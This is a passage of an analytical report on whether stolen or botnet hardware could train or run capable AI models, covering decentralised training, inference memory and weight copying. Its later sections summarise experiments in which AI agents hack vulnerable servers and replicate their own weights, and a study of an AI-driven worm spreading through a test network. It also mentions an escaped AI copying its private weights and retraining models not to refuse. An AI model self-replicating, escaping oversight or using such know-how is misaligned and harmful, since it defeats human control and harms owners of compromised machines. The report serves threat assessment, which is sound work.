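5 × 10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 × 0.4 × 9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 146,000 H100s

H100e figures are based on 8-bit operations, which the chip does twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A training run entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would need only 73,000 H100s. Many developers now seem to train mostly at 8 bits, so the lower figure may be closer to current practice.

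The largest known training run is probably the one behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the run its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* says the chips were from Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation and mentions plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for later models. Each of these chips is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so 100,000 of them equal about 250,000 H100s.

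OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted. If it took 100 days at 40% utilisation, it used between 0.9 × 10^27 FLOP (all at 16 bits) and 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP (all at 8 bits). Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* gives an estimate within that range, about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, for the largest models of 2026. *My picture of the present in AI* includes a calculation that gets the same total from 200,000 H100s running for three months in 8-bit arithmetic.

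| Run | Total FLOP | H100s for 100 days, 16-bit | H100s for 100 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 146,000 | 73,000 |
| Largest models of 2026 (outside estimate) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 380,000 | 190,000 |

The central estimates for exposed Ollama and Ray servers came to about 3,000 H100e. The smallest number in the table is 24 times that.

A thief could make up for a small fleet by running it for longer. At 16 bits, 3,000 H100s would take about 13 years to do as much computation as Grok 4's training run. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months is not worth doing, because someone who starts later with better chips and training methods will finish with a better model. A nine-month run on the scale of Grok 4's would need about 54,000 H100s at 16 bits. A thief with no better option might accept a longer run.

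### Why slow links hurt

Data parallelism is the standard way to divide training among machines. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and uses its own examples to calculate a gradient, a list of corrections with one number per weight. All the machines then combine their gradients to update the weights.

Epoch AI calculated that machines training DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, over home internet connections would spend roughly 5,000 years exchanging data. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of up to 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a machine has to send 671 billion 32-bit numbers and receive as many back, a total of 4.3 × 10^13 bits. At 60 megabits a second, that takes about eight days per update.

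DeepSeek's actual training run took under two months on 2,048 chips in a data center. The 5,000 years are all spent waiting for data, so faster chips would not shorten them. Adding machines would not help much either, because each machine would still have to send and receive a full set of numbers at every update.

Distance alone is a much smaller problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across 23 data centers joined by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated optical fibre. The network would carry 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites, 100 million times a typical home upload speed, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. It would cost about $410 million, which is small compared with the price of the data centers. A thief would have to use the ordinary internet, where even a business line of 10 gigabits a second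 could carry the gradients of only a 560-million-weight model in a second.

### Synchronising less often

Machines can train a model together without exchanging updates after every batch. In DiLoCo, a method that Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, each machine trains its own copy of the model for many "inner steps". The machines then combine their total changes and start the next round from the same weights. DiLoCo worked with as many as 500 inner steps between exchanges and lost only a little quality. That cuts the traffic 500-fold and would bring the 5,000 years down to about ten.

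With the original DiLoCo, machines still sit idle during each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 refinement, exchanges one part of the model at a time while training continues on the rest. It also sends each number in fewer bits. Together, these changes let machines keep training over links with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that ordinary data parallelism needs.

DiLoCo becomes less efficient as nodes are added, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges and averaging them wastes some of the work. A node here is whatever holds one copy, from a single server to a whole data center. Epoch AI reports that going from one node to eight reduces quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 nodes need about six times as much compute as a single data center for the same result.

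A sixfold penalty would raise Grok 4's requirement from 146,000 H100s to about 880,000, or 88 for each of the 10,000 nodes. This estimate is very uncertain because it extends a trend from 8 nodes to 10,000, and nobody has tested the method anywhere near that scale.

Newer methods may also do better. In *SPICE* (2026), each machine exchanges a few weights with many others. When bandwidth is tight, this produces a better model than exchanging more weights with fewer machines, and quality falls less as the number of model copies grows. The method also keeps much of its speed when links slow down temporarily, as home connections often do.

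### Sending fewer bits

Developers can also send less data in each exchange. Using 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones cuts the traffic to a quarter, and 4-bit numbers cut it to an eighth. Some researchers have gone down to a single bit, but Epoch AI notes that nobody has yet shown this to work at scale. Rounding makes each update less accurate, which limits how far developers can reduce the traffic this way.

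SparseLoCo adds a much larger saving by sending only the biggest changes to the weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in training a model with 72 billion weights. The method divides the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes from each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machines also did 30 inner steps between exchanges, so they sent over 4,000 times less data than if they had sent full gradients at every step.

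Leaving out over 98% of the changes would normally do a lot of damage to training. To limit this, each machine keeps a running total of the changes it has not sent and adds it to its next set, so a small but persistent change eventually grows large enough to be sent. This "error feedback" takes extra memory and delays some changes.

For a 72-billion-weight model, one machine's compressed changes are about 2 gigabytes, which take a little over four minutes to upload at 60 megabits a second. But each machine also downloads every other machine's changes. With 20 participants, that is about 40 gigabytes per round, and with 10,000 it would be about 20 terabytes. A much larger network would have to combine the changes before they reach each machine.

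### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo normally require each node to hold the whole model, which rules out home PCs for large models. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, far more than running a model, because the machine also stores the gradient and running averages of past gradients. Training a 72-billion-weight model therefore takes over a terabyte. Each participant in the Covenant run needed a server with at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips with more than twice the H100's speed and memory.

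Pipeline parallelism gets around this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. A batch passes from one machine to the next, and the corrections then travel back the same way. In a 2023 paper on a system called SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues showed that the links between machines hold up the work less as models grow. Doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the data that passes between machines but quadruples the calculation that each machine does.

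The traffic is still heavy because machines must pass data on for every batch, whereas DiLoCo lets them work for long periods without communicating. Protocol Models, a method from the company Pluralis Research, restricts the numbers that pass between layers so that they take up to 100 times less space. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz reports that another method shrinks each transfer 64-fold, from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes. At 60 megabits a second, that cuts the transfer time from 19 seconds to 0.3.

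Pipelining saves memory but makes the machines depend on each other much more. A DiLoCo node that loses its connection can keep training alone for a while, but a pipeline stops if no machine is available to run one of its stages.

### The runs so far

Several groups have used these methods to train real models over the internet. The last column below uses a standard rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per weight per token.

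| Run | Weights | Tokens | Participants | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved nodes, 112 H100s in all | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 3 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 20 servers with eight B200s each | 5 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 3 × 10^22 |
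| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 single A100s | 7 × 10^20 |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these by compute, but training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much. Covenant-72B's participants joined through Templar, a network that pays them in cryptocurrency. Partway through the run, Templar's *Checkpoint One* reported that communication between participants added only 6% to the training time, though some uploads failed.

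The finished model is decent but dated. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centers in 2023 on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes the finished model as the kind people would have enjoyed in 2023 or 2024. The earlier runs did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and the Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2%, about what guessing would get on four-option questions.

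Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but its developer, Macrocosmos, stopped training it after about two days to save money. By then it had been trained on about a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B, so it is a test of speed and not a usable model. While training, the 48 chips ran about 65% as fast as they would have in one data center. They also spent 18% of the time synchronizing, which reduced their overall speed to about 53%. Conditions were favorable, since the chips were in five American data centers with upload speeds around 14 times those of a typical home.

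Pluralis-8B is the training run most relevant to a botnet, because most of its contributors used consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) report in *Agora* that the run lasted 40 days and processed about 170,000 tokens a second. It was 63% as efficient as data-center H100s with the same theoretical computing power. About 22 H100s in a data center could have done the same work at 40% utilisation. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 100 days, at the same rate per contributor, would take over 2 million such contributors, even if the system lost no efficiency as it grew.

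In an earlier run, Pluralis used more than 1,700 consumer GPUs to train a model with 7.5 billion weights. These runs show that home machines can train a model together, but the runs are still a very long way from the frontier.

### Will scattered networks catch up?

Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet is probably feasible at frontier scale, but that developers who train this way are unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade.

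The technical half of that judgement assumes that methods mostly tested separately can be combined. INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI estimates that 4-bit numbers and moderate sparsity would allow a model eight times as large on the same links. Because larger models also need more text, training compute rises with the square of model size, so this model would use 64 times as much. INTELLECT-1's nodes trained for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for seven. Doing most of that synchronisation while training continues, as Streaming DiLoCo does, might double the model's size again and so quadruple the compute.

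Together these steps would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, still 30 times less than Grok 4's. Closing that gap would depend on heavier compression, better links or splitting the model. Much heavier compression has since worked for Covenant-72B, which makes Epoch AI's optimism about bandwidth look reasonable.

The amount of hardware is the harder limit to overcome. Epoch AI found that decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. They would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends held, but Epoch AI doubts that the trends will hold. A network as large as Folding@home at its peak would fall well short of today's frontier. A network with equipment worth as much as Bitcoin's mining network, about $30 billion, could complete a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the estimate for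 the largest models of 2026.

But frontier training runs will also get larger while such a network grows. Nesov expects the largest to reach about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 and 2.2 × 10^29 in 2031. Decentralised training has also grown more slowly than usual over the past year. None of the later runs in the table used as much compute as Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, and Covenant-72B used less than twice as much as Consilience.

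### What changes when the machines are stolen

The participants in these runs all wanted them to succeed, or at least to be paid. Epoch AI thinks good engineering can overcome unreliable machines and untrustworthy participants, but it was considering volunteers and paid contributors, and both problems would be harder to solve on stolen machines.

Stolen machines would differ widely in speed. In experiments with a billion-weight model, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some machines were up to ten times faster than others. Their system sends more work to the fast machines and routes around those that fail. The gaming cards in the Steam survey vary more, with an RTX 5090 about 70 times as fast as a GTX 1650. But the RTX 3060 and the 5090 are within a factor of ten, so a thief could leave out the slowest cards without losing much compute.

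Memory is harder to work around, because a machine that can't hold its share of the model can't help train it. Training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size takes about 10.7 terabytes of memory, as much as 134 H100s or about 900 gaming cards with 12 gigabytes each. If each gaming card held one stage of the model, every batch would have to pass through 900 homes and back, which would take about nine minutes at 0.3 seconds per transfer. This doesn't rule the method out, because many batches can be in transit at once, but Orion-100B was split into only 16 stages, the most of any model in the table.

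If each home card is available only a third of the time, at random, all 900 will practically never be on together, so the thief would need spare copies of every stage. With 29 cards per stage, or about 26,000 in total, there is a 99% chance at any moment that every stage has at least one card running. This is conceivable, since a botnet of a million PCs might have 50,000 to 100,000 usable cards. However, PCs do not switch off at random, because most people in a country go to bed at about the same time.

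Even willing participants come and go often. Pluralis-8B had 669 arrivals and 607 departures in 40 days, or one departure every 95 minutes. Per machine, that is about 100 times the interruption rate Meta reported when training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. The run maintained its speed throughout, which is the best evidence that turnover is manageable.

Stolen machines could be worse because a thief may lose many at once. In the smaller experiments by Avraham and colleagues, training suffered when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in an exchange, although it recovered fully when the system dropped the failing ones. Suddenly losing half the network would be much harsher than any test they describe. A thief with saved copies of the weights could resume from the last one, but only after finding new machines with enough memory.

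Tampering has already disrupted a legitimate project. Cruz writes that when Macrocosmos first opened its training system to the public in June 2025, it failed almost immediately under a combination of overload and attacks. Covenant's organisers dealt with the risk by testing contributions before using them. Their software applied a participant's changes to the model and measured whether its predictions improved, both on the text assigned to that participant and on other text. Participants whose changes helped more on the other text got a negative score, since they had probably copied someone else's work. The software also scaled down unusually large changes so that no single participant could dominate.

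Such checks use compute, so Covenant's software tested only some of the participants in each round. They are also better suited to runs in which most participants are honest. A security company that found the thief's software on a customer's machine could feed bad updates into the run for weeks, and might prefer that to switching the machine off.

A criminal network would also need some central point for the run, and authorities who took it over could stop the training without finding every machine. Covenant's participants, for example, exchanged their changes through Cloudflare's commercial storage service, and Pluralis ran the services that admitted machines to its network and saved copies of the model.

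Servers with AI chips in one cloud region avoid most of these difficulties. If a thief held 300 H100s in one place for 100 days, the chips could do about 10^24 FLOP at 16 bits, twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B. But a thief who uses a stolen account heavily will probably lose it within a few days.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A thief would have little reason to train a model like Covenant-72B, because better ones are free to download. Modifying an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, and some methods work quite well on scattered machines.

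Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller set of examples, usually to give it a skill or change its behaviour. After the main Covenant run, Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 14.8 billion tokens to make it follow instructions. By the same rule of thumb, this took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, just over 1% of the compute for the main run. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s could do it in 23 days, and 64 in three days. Many useful fine-tuning jobs use far fewer examples.

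LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning shortcut, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains extra ones, often less than 1% as many. That saves most of the memory needed for gradients and running averages, and machines that share the work have little data to exchange. A single stolen server is often enough, so the problems of distributed training may never arise. Researchers have also used CocktailSGD, which sends fewer numbers and rounds them, to fine-tune models of up to 20 billion weights over slow links.

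Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason through hard problems. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of reasoning in the best ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating the attempts, which is ordinary inference. Each machine can do this alone and only has to send back text.

INTELLECT-2, from the company Prime Intellect, worked this way. Over 800 nodes generated attempts for a model of 32 billion weights, while a smaller group of machines did the training. Generating the attempts used four times as much compute as training, so about 80% of the compute ran on machines that hardly needed to communicate. The nodes could also use a version of the model a few updates old, so they did not have to wait for the newest one.

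They did have to download the new weights eventually. At 16 bits each, 32 billion weights take up 64 gigabytes, which takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second. A gaming card with 12 gigabytes of memory could not hold them even at 4 bits each. The remaining 20% of the compute also has to run on machines with fast connections and plenty of memory. Fake results are less of a danger than in ordinary training, because the thief can rerun the scoring program on any attempt that comes back.

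Reinforcement learning on a model of this size looks feasible with a few hundred stolen GPUs, if there are enough tasks that a program can score. Leading developers use the same technique on much larger models with far more chips. Their growing use of it does weaken the argument from bandwidth, however. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt cluster to go to generating attempts and synthetic training data, which are easier to spread across many machines than ordinary training. But after showing that scattered machines could do reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, on a centralised cluster.

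## Could stolen machines run capable models?

Running a model is much easier to spread across scattered machines than training one, because each copy can work alone and copies that cooperate mostly exchange text. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents solved a famous problem about fluid flow in 88 hours. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, about three an hour per agent, or 8.5 a second in total. If each message was 2,000 words long and went to one recipient, a single home connection could easily have carried all the traffic.

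Each copy still needs hardware that can hold the model, and most machines can't hold a large one.

### How much memory a model needs

A simple rule gives the amount of fast memory that a model's weights need:

memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 27 billion weights takes up 13.5 gigabytes, which can fit in the memory of a good gaming card. Real 4-bit files are usually somewhat larger because some weights stay at higher precision, so 16 gigabytes of memory is a tight fit and 24 is comfortable. A trillion-weight model takes up 500 gigabytes, most of the 640 gigabytes in a server with eight H100s. A 5-terabyte model needs at least 63 H100s.

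The table also gives the time to copy each model at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed, and at 1 gigabit a second.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | H100s for the weights alone | Copying at 60 megabits/s | Copying at 1 gigabit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | 1 | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 61 GB | 1 | 2.3 hours | 8 minutes |
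| Hypothetical | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 7 | 18.5 hours | 67 minutes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 10 | 30 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 18 | 52 hours | 3.1 hours |
| Hypothetical | 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 63 | 7.7 days | 11 hours |

All the named models are open-weight models from Chinese developers. The sizes of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 come from *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of how well different chips run agents. *AgentX* also puts Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, but that is an outside estimate.

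Neither DeepSeek V4 Pro nor Kimi K3 fits on one eight-H100 server, even at 4-bit precision. A thief would need two servers for the first and three for the second, with fast links between them. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* reports that H100-generation chips struggle to run Kimi K3 for agents, partly because nobody has written well-tuned software for it. A capable AI might be able to write that software.

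Many large models are now "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights. This makes the model faster but saves no memory, since the next token may need different weights.

The same design makes ordinary PCs more useful than their H100e value suggests. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 17.5 gigabytes, which fits in a PC with 32 gigabytes of RAM, and each token requires reading about 1.5 gigabytes. If the PC can read 60 gigabytes a second from RAM, it could write up to 40 tokens a second without a graphics card. But it would be slow to read a long task, taking at least 80 seconds for 27,000 tokens at a thousandth of an H100's speed.

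### Copying the weights

At home upload speeds, copying the 500-gigabyte model would take much of the one to three days that a heavily used cloud account probably lasts. At 1 gigabit a second, it would take just over an hour.

Every machine that has the weights can pass them on, so the number of copies could double each round. Reaching about 1,000 machines would take ten rounds, or nearly eight days at 60 megabits a second and about 11 hours at 1 gigabit a second. These are minimum times because they assume every transfer succeeds and the next machine is always ready.

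Someone running an open-weight model isn't limited by home upload speeds, because each machine can download the weights from a public website. An escaped AI whose weights were private would have to supply the first copy itself.

### Working memory

Each agent also needs working memory, usually called the KV cache. It stores the results of processing earlier tokens, so the model doesn't have to process the whole task again for every new token. The cache grows as the task gets longer.

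Each token adds about 131 kilobytes to the working memory of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes real coding-agent sessions whose inputs averaged about 27,000 tokens and reached about 131,000. One agent running on Llama would need 3.5 gigabytes of working memory at the average length and 17 gigabytes at the maximum, which is slightly more than the model's weights take up at 16 bits. Newer models use much less memory per token, but they work on longer tasks.

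Extra memory is especially valuable once a model's weights fit. Quilici and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on two eight-chip Nvidia servers. The B300 server had 50% more memory than the B200 server but could keep nearly twice as many tokens in working memory (43 million against 22 million), because the weights took up the same space on both. The researchers loaded the B300 server with 384 simultaneous agent sessions, while the B200 server already had to fetch nearly a fifth of its stored results from slower memory with 196.

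A server with eight H100s would have only 140 gigabytes of GPU memory left after loading a 500-gigabyte model. It could run the model, but probably for far fewer agents at once than its arithmetic speed would allow.

### How many agents can one server run?

The number of agents a chip can run at once depends heavily on the chip's age. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays coding-agent sessions and measures how many a system can run at once without falling below a set speed. Nvidia reports the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens a second per agent. An H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, supported 1.4 agents, while a GB300, one of the newest chips in the test, supported 57.5.

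A server with eight H200s could therefore run about 11 agents, and a rack of 72 GB300s could run over 4,000. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so it ran about 23 agents per H100e, 16 times as many as the H200. This difference matters because a thief would mostly find older chips.

A well-tuned server could probably run more than eleven agents. Artificial Analysis configured the H200 test itself, while Nvidia supplied the GB300 configuration, and Artificial Analysis warns that the H200 may have more room for improvement. In early 2025, DeepSeek reported that its eight-chip H800 servers each generated about 14,800 tokens a second, enough for nearly 500 agents at 30 tokens a second. But those servers ran a smaller model and mostly served people chatting, whose requests are much shorter than an agent's. For a large model on H100-class chips, a few dozen agents per server seems a reasonable guess.

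Small models need less hardware, but one GPU still runs only a few agents. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model that fits on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each A100 handled about three requests at a time, and each RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU with 96 gigabytes, handled about six. Agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish, so a GPU can serve somewhat more agents than the number of requests it handles at once.

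### What would 10,000 agents need?

OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion output tokens while working on the Navier–Stokes problem. That averages about 41 tokens a second per agent, for 10,000 agents over 88 hours. OpenAI has not said which chips it used or how many, so the table below gives several rough estimates.

| Basis for the estimate | Hardware for 10,000 agents | H100e |
|---|---|---|
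| DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s, 57.5 agents per chip | 174 GB300s | 435 |
| A model that fits on one A100, three agents per chip | 3,300 A100s | 1,100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro on H200s, 1.4 agents per chip | 7,100 H200s | 7,100 |
| OpenAI's run, from the public price of GPT-6 Astra | Not known | 5,700 |
| OpenAI's run, if it cost $5 million | Not known | 19,000 |

The two DeepSeek rows assume 30 tokens a second, so they are a little low for agents as busy as OpenAI's.

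The last two rows are based on token prices. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The 130 billion for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. DeepSeek's 2025 figures imply about 320 chips for every $100,000 of daily token sales, which gives 5,700 chips. OpenAI used an internal model that is more capable than Astra and may need more hardware per token.

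Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI executives, solving the problem cost "millions of dollars". At $3 an hour, $5 million would rent about 19,000 H100s for 88 hours, and $2 million would rent about 7,600. OpenAI's run therefore probably used between 5,000 and 20,000 H100e. A thief with the right chips could run as many agents with far less compute by using a good open-weight model, but the agents would be less capable.

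Smaller groups of agents can also solve hard problems. OpenAI reports that nearly 100 agents solved a related problem on the Euler equations in about 50 hours. At the benchmark's rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 100 agents would need about 71 H200s, or a share of a larger system equal to about two GB300s. A thief could plausibly hold that much hardware for two days, but would be unlikely to have the model OpenAI used.

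### Splitting one model over the internet

An attacker with many small machines could try to split a large model among them. *Benchmarking LLM Inference on Desktop-Scale NVIDIA Grace Blackwell Clusters* (2026) compares two ways to do this. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the machines, which then have to combine their results about twice per layer for each token. Pipeline parallelism gives each machine a block of consecutive layers, so, as in training, data passes between machines only where one block ends and the next begins.

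Machines running a model together exchange little data while it generates text. For Llama 3.1 8B, each exchange in tensor parallelism carries 8 kilobytes per token, and each transfer in a pipeline carries 16 kilobytes. The main problem is network delay. The model has 32 layers, so tensor parallelism requires about 64 exchanges per token. If each takes 40 milliseconds, as is common over long distances, one token takes about 2.6 seconds. A pipeline of two machines needs only one trip out and one back per token, which takes about 80 milliseconds.

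Measured speeds are close to what this delay allows. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 32-layer model with its first two and last two layers on a local machine and the rest on a rented GPU. The model generated about 8 tokens a second when the round trip took 85 milliseconds, and about 11 when it took 80. The delay alone would have limited it to about 12. These speeds are fast enough for a person reading the answer, but only about a quarter of the average speed of OpenAI's agents.

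The delay grows with the number of machines. A 500-gigabyte model would need at least 42 gaming cards with 12 gigabytes each, not counting working memory. With a 40-millisecond delay between homes, each token would take 1.7 seconds to pass through all of them, and a 1,000-token reply would take 28 minutes. The cards could process other agents' tokens in the meantime, so their total output might be respectable, but each agent would be extremely slow. If one PC was switched off, every agent would have to wait for a replacement with the same layers and for the lost working memory to be restored.

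Some techniques that speed up models in data centers can slow them down over slow links. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) found that sending the extra guesses over the internet could make this slower than ordinary decoding. The split-inference study tried a different method of guessing several tokens at once, and generation slowed to about 1.5 tokens a second.

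Compression and better software will help, but they cannot remove the time data takes to travel between machines. Someone with thousands of scattered gaming PCs would usually do better to run a small model on each one than to split a large model across them.

### Palisade's replication test

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether models can set up working copies on machines they have broken into. The first comes from Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single instruction to take over a vulnerable test server and install a working model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

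| Model running the agent | Hardware for that model | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic's service | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI's service | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | 4 of 31 (13%) |

Only the Qwen agents copied their own weights. Claude and GPT installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead, because their own weights stayed with their developers. The success rates, including the 81%, leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused in 77 of 124 runs, and counting those refusals as failures, it succeeded in only 7% of attempts. However, someone who controls an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

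Getting the copy to run was often harder than breaking in. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in all 37 runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, succeeded in 29 of 36. Getting a copy running is ordinary system administration, a skill AI developers are trying to improve in their models, so it is unlikely to remain an obstacle for long.

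The files for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B were about 119 gigabytes, or roughly 8 bits per weight, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. But in most runs, the agent and its target were in separate containers on the same GPU server, so the copying did not depend on an internet connection.

Air and colleagues also tested a chain of copies over the internet, using four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with one A100 or H100. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine, and it copied itself to the second, which copied itself to the third, and so on. The three replications took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. This is good evidence that such a chain is possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would work. If each replication had a 33% chance of success and only one try, all three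 would succeed about 4% of the time.

The targets were deliberately weak. Each had a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the defences that a company would normally use. The researchers also directed the agent to a machine with a suitable GPU. They acknowledge all this, and say that finding reachable, vulnerable GPU servers would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. The scarcity of GPUs on exposed Ollama and Ray servers suggests they are right.

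### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, studied how an AI-driven worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) spreads through an isolated network of 33 virtual machines. The network included Linux servers, Windows machines and simulated household devices, and the researchers labelled five of the machines as GPU machines. The worm started on one machine and ran for seven days without human help. The researchers repeated this 15 times.

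On average, the worm placed working copies of itself on 20.4 of the 33 machines, or 62%. It took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of calls to the language model. Older worms, which carry a fixed attack, can spread far faster.

The researchers designed the worm to run its language model on the GPU machines it captured, with weaker machines sending their requests to those GPUs. But in the main experiment the captured machines had no real GPUs. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for all 15 runs, so they put them in a shared pool outside the test network and ran the language model there for every copy of the worm. The 62% result therefore doesn't show that the worm could run its model on stolen compute.

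The researchers tested that step separately on machines with real GPUs, giving the agent full access at the start. The agent set up the language model and launched a new copy of the worm in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), compared with 30 of 32 (94%) when the new copy could use a model running elsewhere. Most of the difference came from trouble installing and configuring the software that runs the model, much as in Palisade's test.

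The main experiment shows how little compute an AI-driven worm needs. Each run had the equivalent of two GPUs from the pool, which together have roughly the computing power of one H100 and can handle about ten requests at a time. One captured server with eight H100s could support a much larger worm, most of it on machines that could not run the model themselves.

As in Palisade's test, the network was easier to attack than a real one. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach all the others, and none ran security software. The researchers also left out features that would hide the worm, so it might have been easy to catch on a monitored network. Neither experiment's success rate should be applied to the internet at large.

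### How capable are the models that fit?

The best models a thief could download are the leading open-weight ones. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 1 June 2026, Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards of Epoch AI found that these had trailed the best closed models by about four months since January. The open-weight models are usually very large, so running one takes at least a well-equipped server and often several.

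Models that fit on a gaming card are further behind the frontier. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best of them trail it by a year or less on several measures. If that still holds, a good gaming card in December 2026 can run a model about as capable on those measures as the best models of late 2025. But only a minority of home PCs have enough graphics memory for a 27-billion-weight model.

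Benchmarks probably overstate small models' abilities. Guan and colleagues found that their single-GPU model knew less about specialised subjects than larger models, lost track of long tasks and often made small errors in code. They got around many of these weaknesses by giving the model reference material and breaking its work into short steps. In Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than both.

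### What falling costs do to a stolen fleet

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If this continues, work that takes 10,000 H100s today will take the equivalent of about 770 in a year and 59 in two years.

The rate varies widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. At the slower rate, the number of H100s needed would fall only from 10,000 to about 3,100 after a year.

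A thief who kept the same chips would not get the full benefit, because part of the fall comes from newer chips and lower prices. If those account for a factor of two, then after a year better models and software would let the old chips do about 6.5 times as much work of the same quality. The thief would also have to keep replacing lost machines, since few would last a year.

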